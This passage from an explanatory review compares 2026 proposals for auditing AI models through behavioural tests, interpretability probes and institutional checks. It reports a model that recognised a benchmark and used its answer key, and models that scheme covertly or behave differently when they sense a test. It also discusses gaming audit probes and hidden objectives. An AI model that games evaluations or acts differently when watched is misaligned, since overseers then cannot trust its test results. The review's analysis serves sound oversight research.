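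The main counterexample comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the recognition rate from the AUROC and report a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its behaviour.

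The subtraction mixes two measures. The 45% is the share of hazards the model caught, while an AUROC also takes false alarms into account. For a classifier that only answers yes or no, the AUROC is the average of the share of hazards it catches and the share of harmless cases it passes. Qwen passed 84.4% of the harmless cases, so its AUROC is

(45.1% + 84.4%) / 2 ≈ 65%

and the like-for-like gap is about 33 points. The probe's score may also be flattering. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell invented cases from real messages would already score about 0.83.

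Basu and colleagues also tried to use the internal information to correct the model. Adjusting sparse autoencoder features changed none of its decisions. Adding a direction to the activations worked best, correcting 19 of the 79 missed hazards but undoing 4 of the 65 correct detections. This is strong evidence against assuming that people can repair a model because they can read something in its activations. It is weaker evidence against using internals to find problems, since a hospital could run the probe as a separate alarm without changing the model. Together with the mixed results of the audit experiments, it suggests that the premise holds for some methods and claims but not in general.

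Access has become easier to arrange since Anthropic and OpenAI let a few outside assessors work inside the companies in autumn 2026, but it may not be the main obstacle. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), nobody can yet credibly claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, and this is largely true even of open-weight models, which anyone can inspect. Seth and Sankarapu agree that white-box access does not make concepts easy to separate. Access would let researchers find out which methods work, which is a good reason to experiment but not yet a reason to make deployment depend on the results.

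### The pilot protocol

Seth and Sankarapu designed their enclave pilot as such an experiment, and specify it closely enough for two laboratories to run it independently.

| Element | What the protocol requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The form "the model reliably does Φ in context C", where the verifier can decide Φ on test data it controls | Excludes claims too vague to check |
| Evidence | A linear probe, an activation-patching result and a comparison before and after safety training, alongside ordinary refusal rates | A flaw in one method is less likely to affect the others |
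| Floors | Minimum scores that the verifier or another independent body sets in advance | The provider cannot bargain them down |
| Reproduction | The verifier repeats each result in a secure enclave with the provider's published code, and logs any deviation | The weights and training data stay sealed |
| Compute | A fixed budget, such as one day on an Nvidia H100 chip | The provider cannot keep adding work, and the verifier cannot search indefinitely for a failure |
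| Publication | A report that the results were reproduced, partially reproduced or not reproduced | The provider cannot bury a failure |

For a model that should refuse to help make biological weapons, the probe would predict from the activations whether a prompt asks for such help. Patching would identify the components the model needs to refuse reliably. The comparison would show that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during safety training rather than during pretraining. Each result has its own minimum standard of evidence.

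| Evidence | Floor | An example that just passes, or passes easily |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | AUROC of at least 0.95 on new scenarios that involve concealment | 0.95 |
| Ablation | An effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate | The refusal rate averages 96% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and falls to 93% without the component |
| Before and after | Any increase | The probe's AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.97 |

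The provider and the verifier can agree on stricter thresholds but not looser ones. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer's submission under Article 55 of the EU AI Act could include a machine-readable certificate from a 72-hour audit, with these scores and the enclave's hash.

The floors are a useful start, but a model could clear them with little evidence. The 0.95 floor comes from Apollo Research's results with probes for deception. Recognising a request about biological weapons is a different and probably easier task, and a classifier that reads only the prompt might do equally well at it. The ablation floor depends on how much the refusal rate normally varies. If the standard deviation were 0.2 percentage points, a fall from 96% to 95.7% would pass. The floors also do not require the component to matter more than a randomly chosen one, which Mechanistic Validity requires for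 the second of its five grades.

A larger problem is that the claim form excludes the claims that motivated the proposal. No test set can decide whether a model has a hidden objective, so a provider could not submit a claim about one. Whether a model reliably refuses certain requests is largely a question about outputs rather than internals. The pilot could show that outsiders can reproduce mechanistic results, which would be valuable, but it would not close the audit gap for hidden objectives.

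### Model size and the enclave

The pilot is feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Seth and Sankarapu, current enclaves cannot run models above 405 billion parameters without prohibitive overhead, so full patching is not feasible at that size.

Model size matters because the weights may not fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, 140 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 810 for a 405-billion-parameter model. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the largest model needs at least 11 chips just to hold its weights, and the enclave has to protect the data that passes between them.

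Patching also requires many runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 attention heads each. Patching every head once on 100 prompts would take about 1.6 million runs, or roughly 19 per second for a day. An investigator can save time by testing only the heads that a quicker method flagged, but may miss others. Some of the most detailed methods exceed the compute budget even on small models. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of replacement model, which mimics the original with interpretable features, can take thousands of chip-hours for a model of 9 billion parameters.

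To compare the model before and after safety training, the verifier also needs the base model, which developers regard as commercially sensitive. Seth and Sankarapu say this comparison is not yet practical. For a closed model of 70 billion parameters, the provider may therefore be able to supply only the probe and a limited patching result. The protocol would work best on open-weight models whose developers also release the base version, and worst on the largest closed models, which are the main subject of the laws on catastrophic risk.

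### Training a model to pass

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace one kind of weak assurance with another that looks more scientific. A probe can give the same result every time, and an ablation can have the predicted effect, even if neither concerns the part of the model that keeps it safe. A provider could also deliberately train the model so that its activations separate cleanly for the probe and one group of heads visibly controls refusal on the kinds of prompt a verifier is likely to use. A different mechanism could control refusal on other prompts.

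They would require all three results together. If an unsafe model had a 20% chance of meeting each minimum score by luck, and the results were independent, it would meet all three only 0.8% of the time. But a provider that has read the protocol can train the model for all three at once, so the results would no longer be independent. The model's chance of passing could then approach 100%, and a perfect enclave would still reproduce every score faithfully.

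Cheating would be harder if the verifier chose the layers and the kind of probe after the provider had submitted the model, kept some tests secret and replaced them regularly. These changes would take time and conflict with the protocol's reliance on the provider's own code. Barez and colleagues add that even if the provider is honest, sufficiently capable models might learn to spread a computation over many components or otherwise resist known methods. Better methods could then create pressure towards models that are harder to inspect.

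Seth and Sankarapu do not claim to have solved this. They want governments to narrow the claims developers must support, rather than standardise a weak substitute, if pilots cannot make the evidence reliable enough. They would also revise their position if the three kinds of evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing sound models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

### The open-box fallacy

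Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, accept that evidence about internals is useful but call it a fallacy to make it the deciding condition for deployment. They first argue that regulators should authorise one use by one named deployer, because a model can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. In a field experiment, access to AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution on one complex managerial task. Authorising the model as a whole would therefore cover tasks at which it fails.

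They then argue that societies have long authorised people whose thinking nobody can inspect. Hospitals rely on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability for malpractice and the power to withdraw a licence, without needing a theory of a surgeon's brain. On this view, requiring a mechanistic account of an AI system applies a different kind of standard from the one people apply to human experts, not just a stricter one.

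The comparison with surgeons is persuasive for ordinary mistakes but less so for hidden objectives, because some of the safeguards depend on surgeons' circumstances and motives. A surgeon has a career to lose, operates on one patient at a time and shares most motives with the people who judge the work. Liability for an AI system's errors deters the deployer, not the model, and thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day. Konrad and colleagues say they want people only to borrow the institutions, not to treat AI as a human expert, but those institutions still work best when failures are visible and come one at a time.

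Critics can also reply that interpretability is necessary for detecting deceptive internal objectives. Konrad and colleagues accept that it is plausibly the most direct signal, and that it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable one. They deny that it should be required in every case, and cite the 53-point gap as proof that understanding does not give control. But that result concerns repairing errors, so it does not count against the critics' point about detecting deceptive objectives.

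### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues propose a measure called Verification Coverage in place of a test of internals. It has six components, each scored 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not. Here is how the bank's summariser might score.

| Component | What it measures | The bank's summariser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised purpose | 98% of requests are for loan summaries | 1 |
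| Verifier strength | Whether somebody can check the outputs | An employee compares each summary with the application | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Whether the deployer would detect failures and drift after release | The bank does not track errors in live use | 0 |
| Accountability clarity | Whether a named party is responsible | The bank's head of lending | 1 |
| Contestability | Whether affected people can get reasons and appeal | Applicants can appeal, and the bank records the results | 1 |
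| Revocation readiness | Whether rules set in advance say when to withdraw the system | Five successful appeals in a month suspend it | 1 |

The result is the lowest of the six scores:

VC_min = min(1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) = 0

so the bank may not use the summariser. An average would hide the gap. With equal weights it would be 5/6, or 0.83, and if an evaluator gave monitoring a weight of only 5%, the weighted sum would be 0.95. Konrad and colleagues allow evaluators to report such a sum, but only together with the six scores. If the bank began to check 300 random summaries every month against the original applications, the minimum would rise to 1. Even then, the measure would only permit a regulator to consider the deployment.

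Scoring a component 0 or 1 still requires judgement about, for example, whether 98% of requests is enough, or what would be enough for a hospital. The measure also has no component for evidence about internals, which can affect the score only through the six components it does have. A model with a hidden objective could therefore get six 1s. Monitoring and revocation would limit the damage if the objective showed itself in small, reversible ways, such as slanted summaries that applicants could appeal, but they would help little if the first sign were an agent destroying a company's backups.

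Konrad and colleagues also rate five existing areas of regulation, mostly American, as high, medium or low on each component. The ratings apply to the rules and institutions, not to any particular model.

| Area | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | H | H | L | H | M | M |
| Credit | H | M | L | H | H | M |
| Employment | H | M | M | M | M | L |
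| Autonomous systems and critical infrastructure | M | M | H | M | L | M |
| Criminal justice | M | L | L | H | L | L |

US credit applicants are well placed to contest a refusal because lenders must give specific reasons for it, but the public rarely learns whether a lender's model has drifted. In hiring, New York City requires a recent bias audit of automated tools, but the audit may not give a rejected applicant a useful way to challenge the decision.

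Every area has at least one low rating, which weakens the claim that institutions already govern opaque expertise well. In medicine, a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study for monitoring after release. If the documents reflect practice, the minimum rule would block the other 630. This might be the right result, but Verification Coverage would then be a demanding reform rather than a description of how regulators already decide.

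### What an inspection of internals leaves open

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives another reason not to base a deployment decision on internals alone. Suppose a model accurately predicts how long job applicants would stay, and an employer reads a low score as a lack of diligence. Complete access to the weights would show how the model calculates the score but not whether the score measures diligence, since people also leave because of bad working conditions.

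The identification problem also applies to the world outside the model. If a health authority records 1,000 cases of a disease, there may have been 10,000 infections of which doctors detected 10%, or 2,000 of which they detected 50%. A perfectly transparent model of recorded cases fits both. Likewise, an auditor could prove that layer 1 of the lending model subtracts 2 points for the district and still not know whether people there repay less often or the bank's branches used to refuse them unfairly. Mukundan and colleagues would require an institution to write a "Validity Case" that states the claim about a person, the evidence for it and the uses it justifies. If the evidence fails, the institution would have to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it has made.

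Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes the opposite view of opacity, arguing that people accept an authority as rightful partly because it gives them reasons they can understand, so an opaque system lacks legitimacy however accurate it is. This is a serious objection to deciding on measured performance alone. A patching result would not meet the objection either, because a refused applicant could not understand it. The contestability component of Verification Coverage comes closer to meeting it, provided that the bank gives its real reasons.

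Developers can now produce safety documents quickly with AI, so a well-organised document no longer shows that anybody understands it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want the person who signs the approval to state in writing why they understand the decision, the system and the safety argument well enough, and to list what they do not understand and whether it matters. Tests would check whether they can explain the argument, predict what would happen if part of it failed, and revise it. The team has devised such tests for two scenarios but has not yet tried them on anyone. At the bank, the requirement would apply to the head of lending, who might reasonably write that nobody there knows how the summariser works and that the employees' checks make this acceptable.

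### Behaviour first, internals if available

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that models may behave differently when they are tested. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a web research benchmark, found the answer key and used it, so the score partly measured something other than research ability.

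They define the Evaluation Differential as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like settings and P_D is its rate in settings like real use. Suppose tests find that a model schemes, or secretly works against its instructions, in 5% of cases, and the developer claims that the rate in real use is at most 10%. If other evidence suggests an ED of −20 percentage points, the real rate is 5 − (−20) = 25%, and the claim is false although the test seemed to confirm it. The claim survives only if the real rate is no more than 5 points above the test rate.

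One model might always show the behaviour in test-like settings and never in realistic ones, while another shows it half the time in both. A benchmark with equal numbers of both settings gives each model 50%. The developer cannot find the difference by running more tests and averaging them, so the auditor has to measure the two settings separately.

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe four layers of evidence for doing so.

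| Layer | What the auditor looks at | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural differential | Whether the model acts differently in test-like and realistic settings | Queries | Does not identify the cause |
| Verbalised recognition | Whether the model's text mentions a test | Outputs, and the chain of thought if available | Training can remove the words but leave the behaviour |
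| Latent recognition | Whether the activations carry signs of a test | Usually the developer's cooperation | The method may be unreliable, and a sign of recognition does not prove a change in behaviour |
| Sensitivity to cues | Which clues change the behaviour when the auditor removes them one at a time | Many queries | Can miss clues that work only in combination |

Deployment decisions should rest first on evidence about behaviour, because safety claims concern what a model does and outsiders can study that without a laboratory's permission. If they rested mainly on evidence of latent recognition, every independent audit would depend on the company being audited for access to the model's internals.

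The examples in the paper show how the layers combine. Using natural language autoencoders, Anthropic found signs that a model suspected it was being tested in about 26% of problems on a programming benchmark. Nobody had measured whether the model programmed differently when it suspected a test, so Vishwarupe and colleagues treat its real-world performance as undetermined. OpenAI and Apollo Research did test for such an effect on scheming. They trained a model to scheme less, then suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and its covert behaviour increased again. The training had therefore reduced scheming partly by making the model more aware of tests, so its low rate of scheming in tests does not establish a low rate in use.

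The audit results in a restricted claim. The auditor can usually keep "the model can do this task" as a claim about the tested conditions. "The model does this in 5% of conversations" becomes weaker, and the auditor may have to drop "it does this in fewer than 10%." If the auditor cannot construct a realistic setting, the claim remains undetermined.

If the developer alone decided which setting counts as "realistic", it could choose one that made the model look good, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors and deployers to be able to contest the choice. The bank is well placed to do so, because it has thousands of real applications and could replay them without any signs of a test.

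The method has the same limits as all behavioural evidence. With 200 conversations in each setting, an auditor would easily tell a 5% rate from a 25% rate, but would almost certainly miss misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 real conversations. Putting behaviour first lets more people audit a model, but it doesn't make hidden objectives any easier to rule out.

### Interpretability as a design requirement

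All these proposals take the model as the developer built it. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) instead proposes that developers build models that are easier to inspect, with separate modules, few active parts at a time and limits on how many concepts one unit can represent. The model would also have "audit hooks", which write tamper-proof records of its internal states, and would keep a history of where its representations came from. Investigators would be able to change one part without disturbing the rest. Seth and Sankarapu also wrote the pilot proposal.

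In the toy lending model, one number in the stream is labeled "district". If the software firm had to keep that label and log the number for every decision, a regulator could check the penalty in minutes. Sengupta and colleagues give a similar example, in which a regulator confirms that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination law. They expect insurers, certifiers and buyers to want such evidence too, which could give developers a commercial reason to provide it.

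The first objection is that the constraints reduce a model's raw capacity, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. Barez and colleagues report that models with enforced sparsity lose accuracy but can recover it if the developer makes them larger. A small lender's scoring model could probably tolerate the constraints easily, because it has a few dozen inputs and a simple formula may predict almost as well. Nobody has shown that a leading language model could too, and a developer that accepted the constraints when its competitors did not would risk falling behind them.

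A labelled part can also be misleading. If the model learned to infer the district from an applicant's employer, the number labelled "district" could stay at 0 while the model still lowered the applicant's score because of the district. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing account fails under scrutiny. Checking a design requirement would therefore take the same interventions and controls as checking any other mechanistic claim, though they would be easier to run.

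### Where the views really differ

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Konrad and colleagues argue against the demand that evidence about internals decide every deployment, but Seth and Sankarapu do not demand this, and both papers accept behavioural tests, documents and internals as evidence. Sengupta and colleagues come closest to demanding it, since they call interpretability a requirement for systems that people can audit and trust.

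Three proposals differ on what should happen when nobody can support an important claim about a model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu would have the law stop requiring the claim. Konrad and colleagues would ban autonomous use wherever no plausible check exists, but would let the system advise a named person who decides. Barez and colleagues would generally let developers deploy once they meet well-defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. They also want reports to state how much of the model investigators searched, as in "we found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring 10% of connections". For an autonomous agent in a power grid, the first proposal could lead to a certificate that omits the unsupported claim, the second to a ban, and the third to a case-by-case decision.

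They also differ on whose cooperation an audit may depend on. The pilot needs the provider to cooperate, and design requirements need that cooperation years earlier. Vishwarupe and colleagues prefer weaker evidence that any auditor can collect. A regulator that can legally demand access has less reason than a bank to accept weaker evidence.

The remaining disagreement is about whether serious failures usually give some warning in ordinary use. If they do, monitoring, appeals and the power to withdraw a system can catch most of them, and evidence about internals is a useful extra. If a model could behave well for a year and then cause irreversible harm, monitoring would catch the failure too late, and even imperfect evidence about internals would be worth considerable money and delay. The bank can settle this for its summariser by looking at how much harm the worst summary could do. For the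 most capable agents, researchers disagree about how likely such a failure is, and a clean monitoring record cannot resolve the disagreement.
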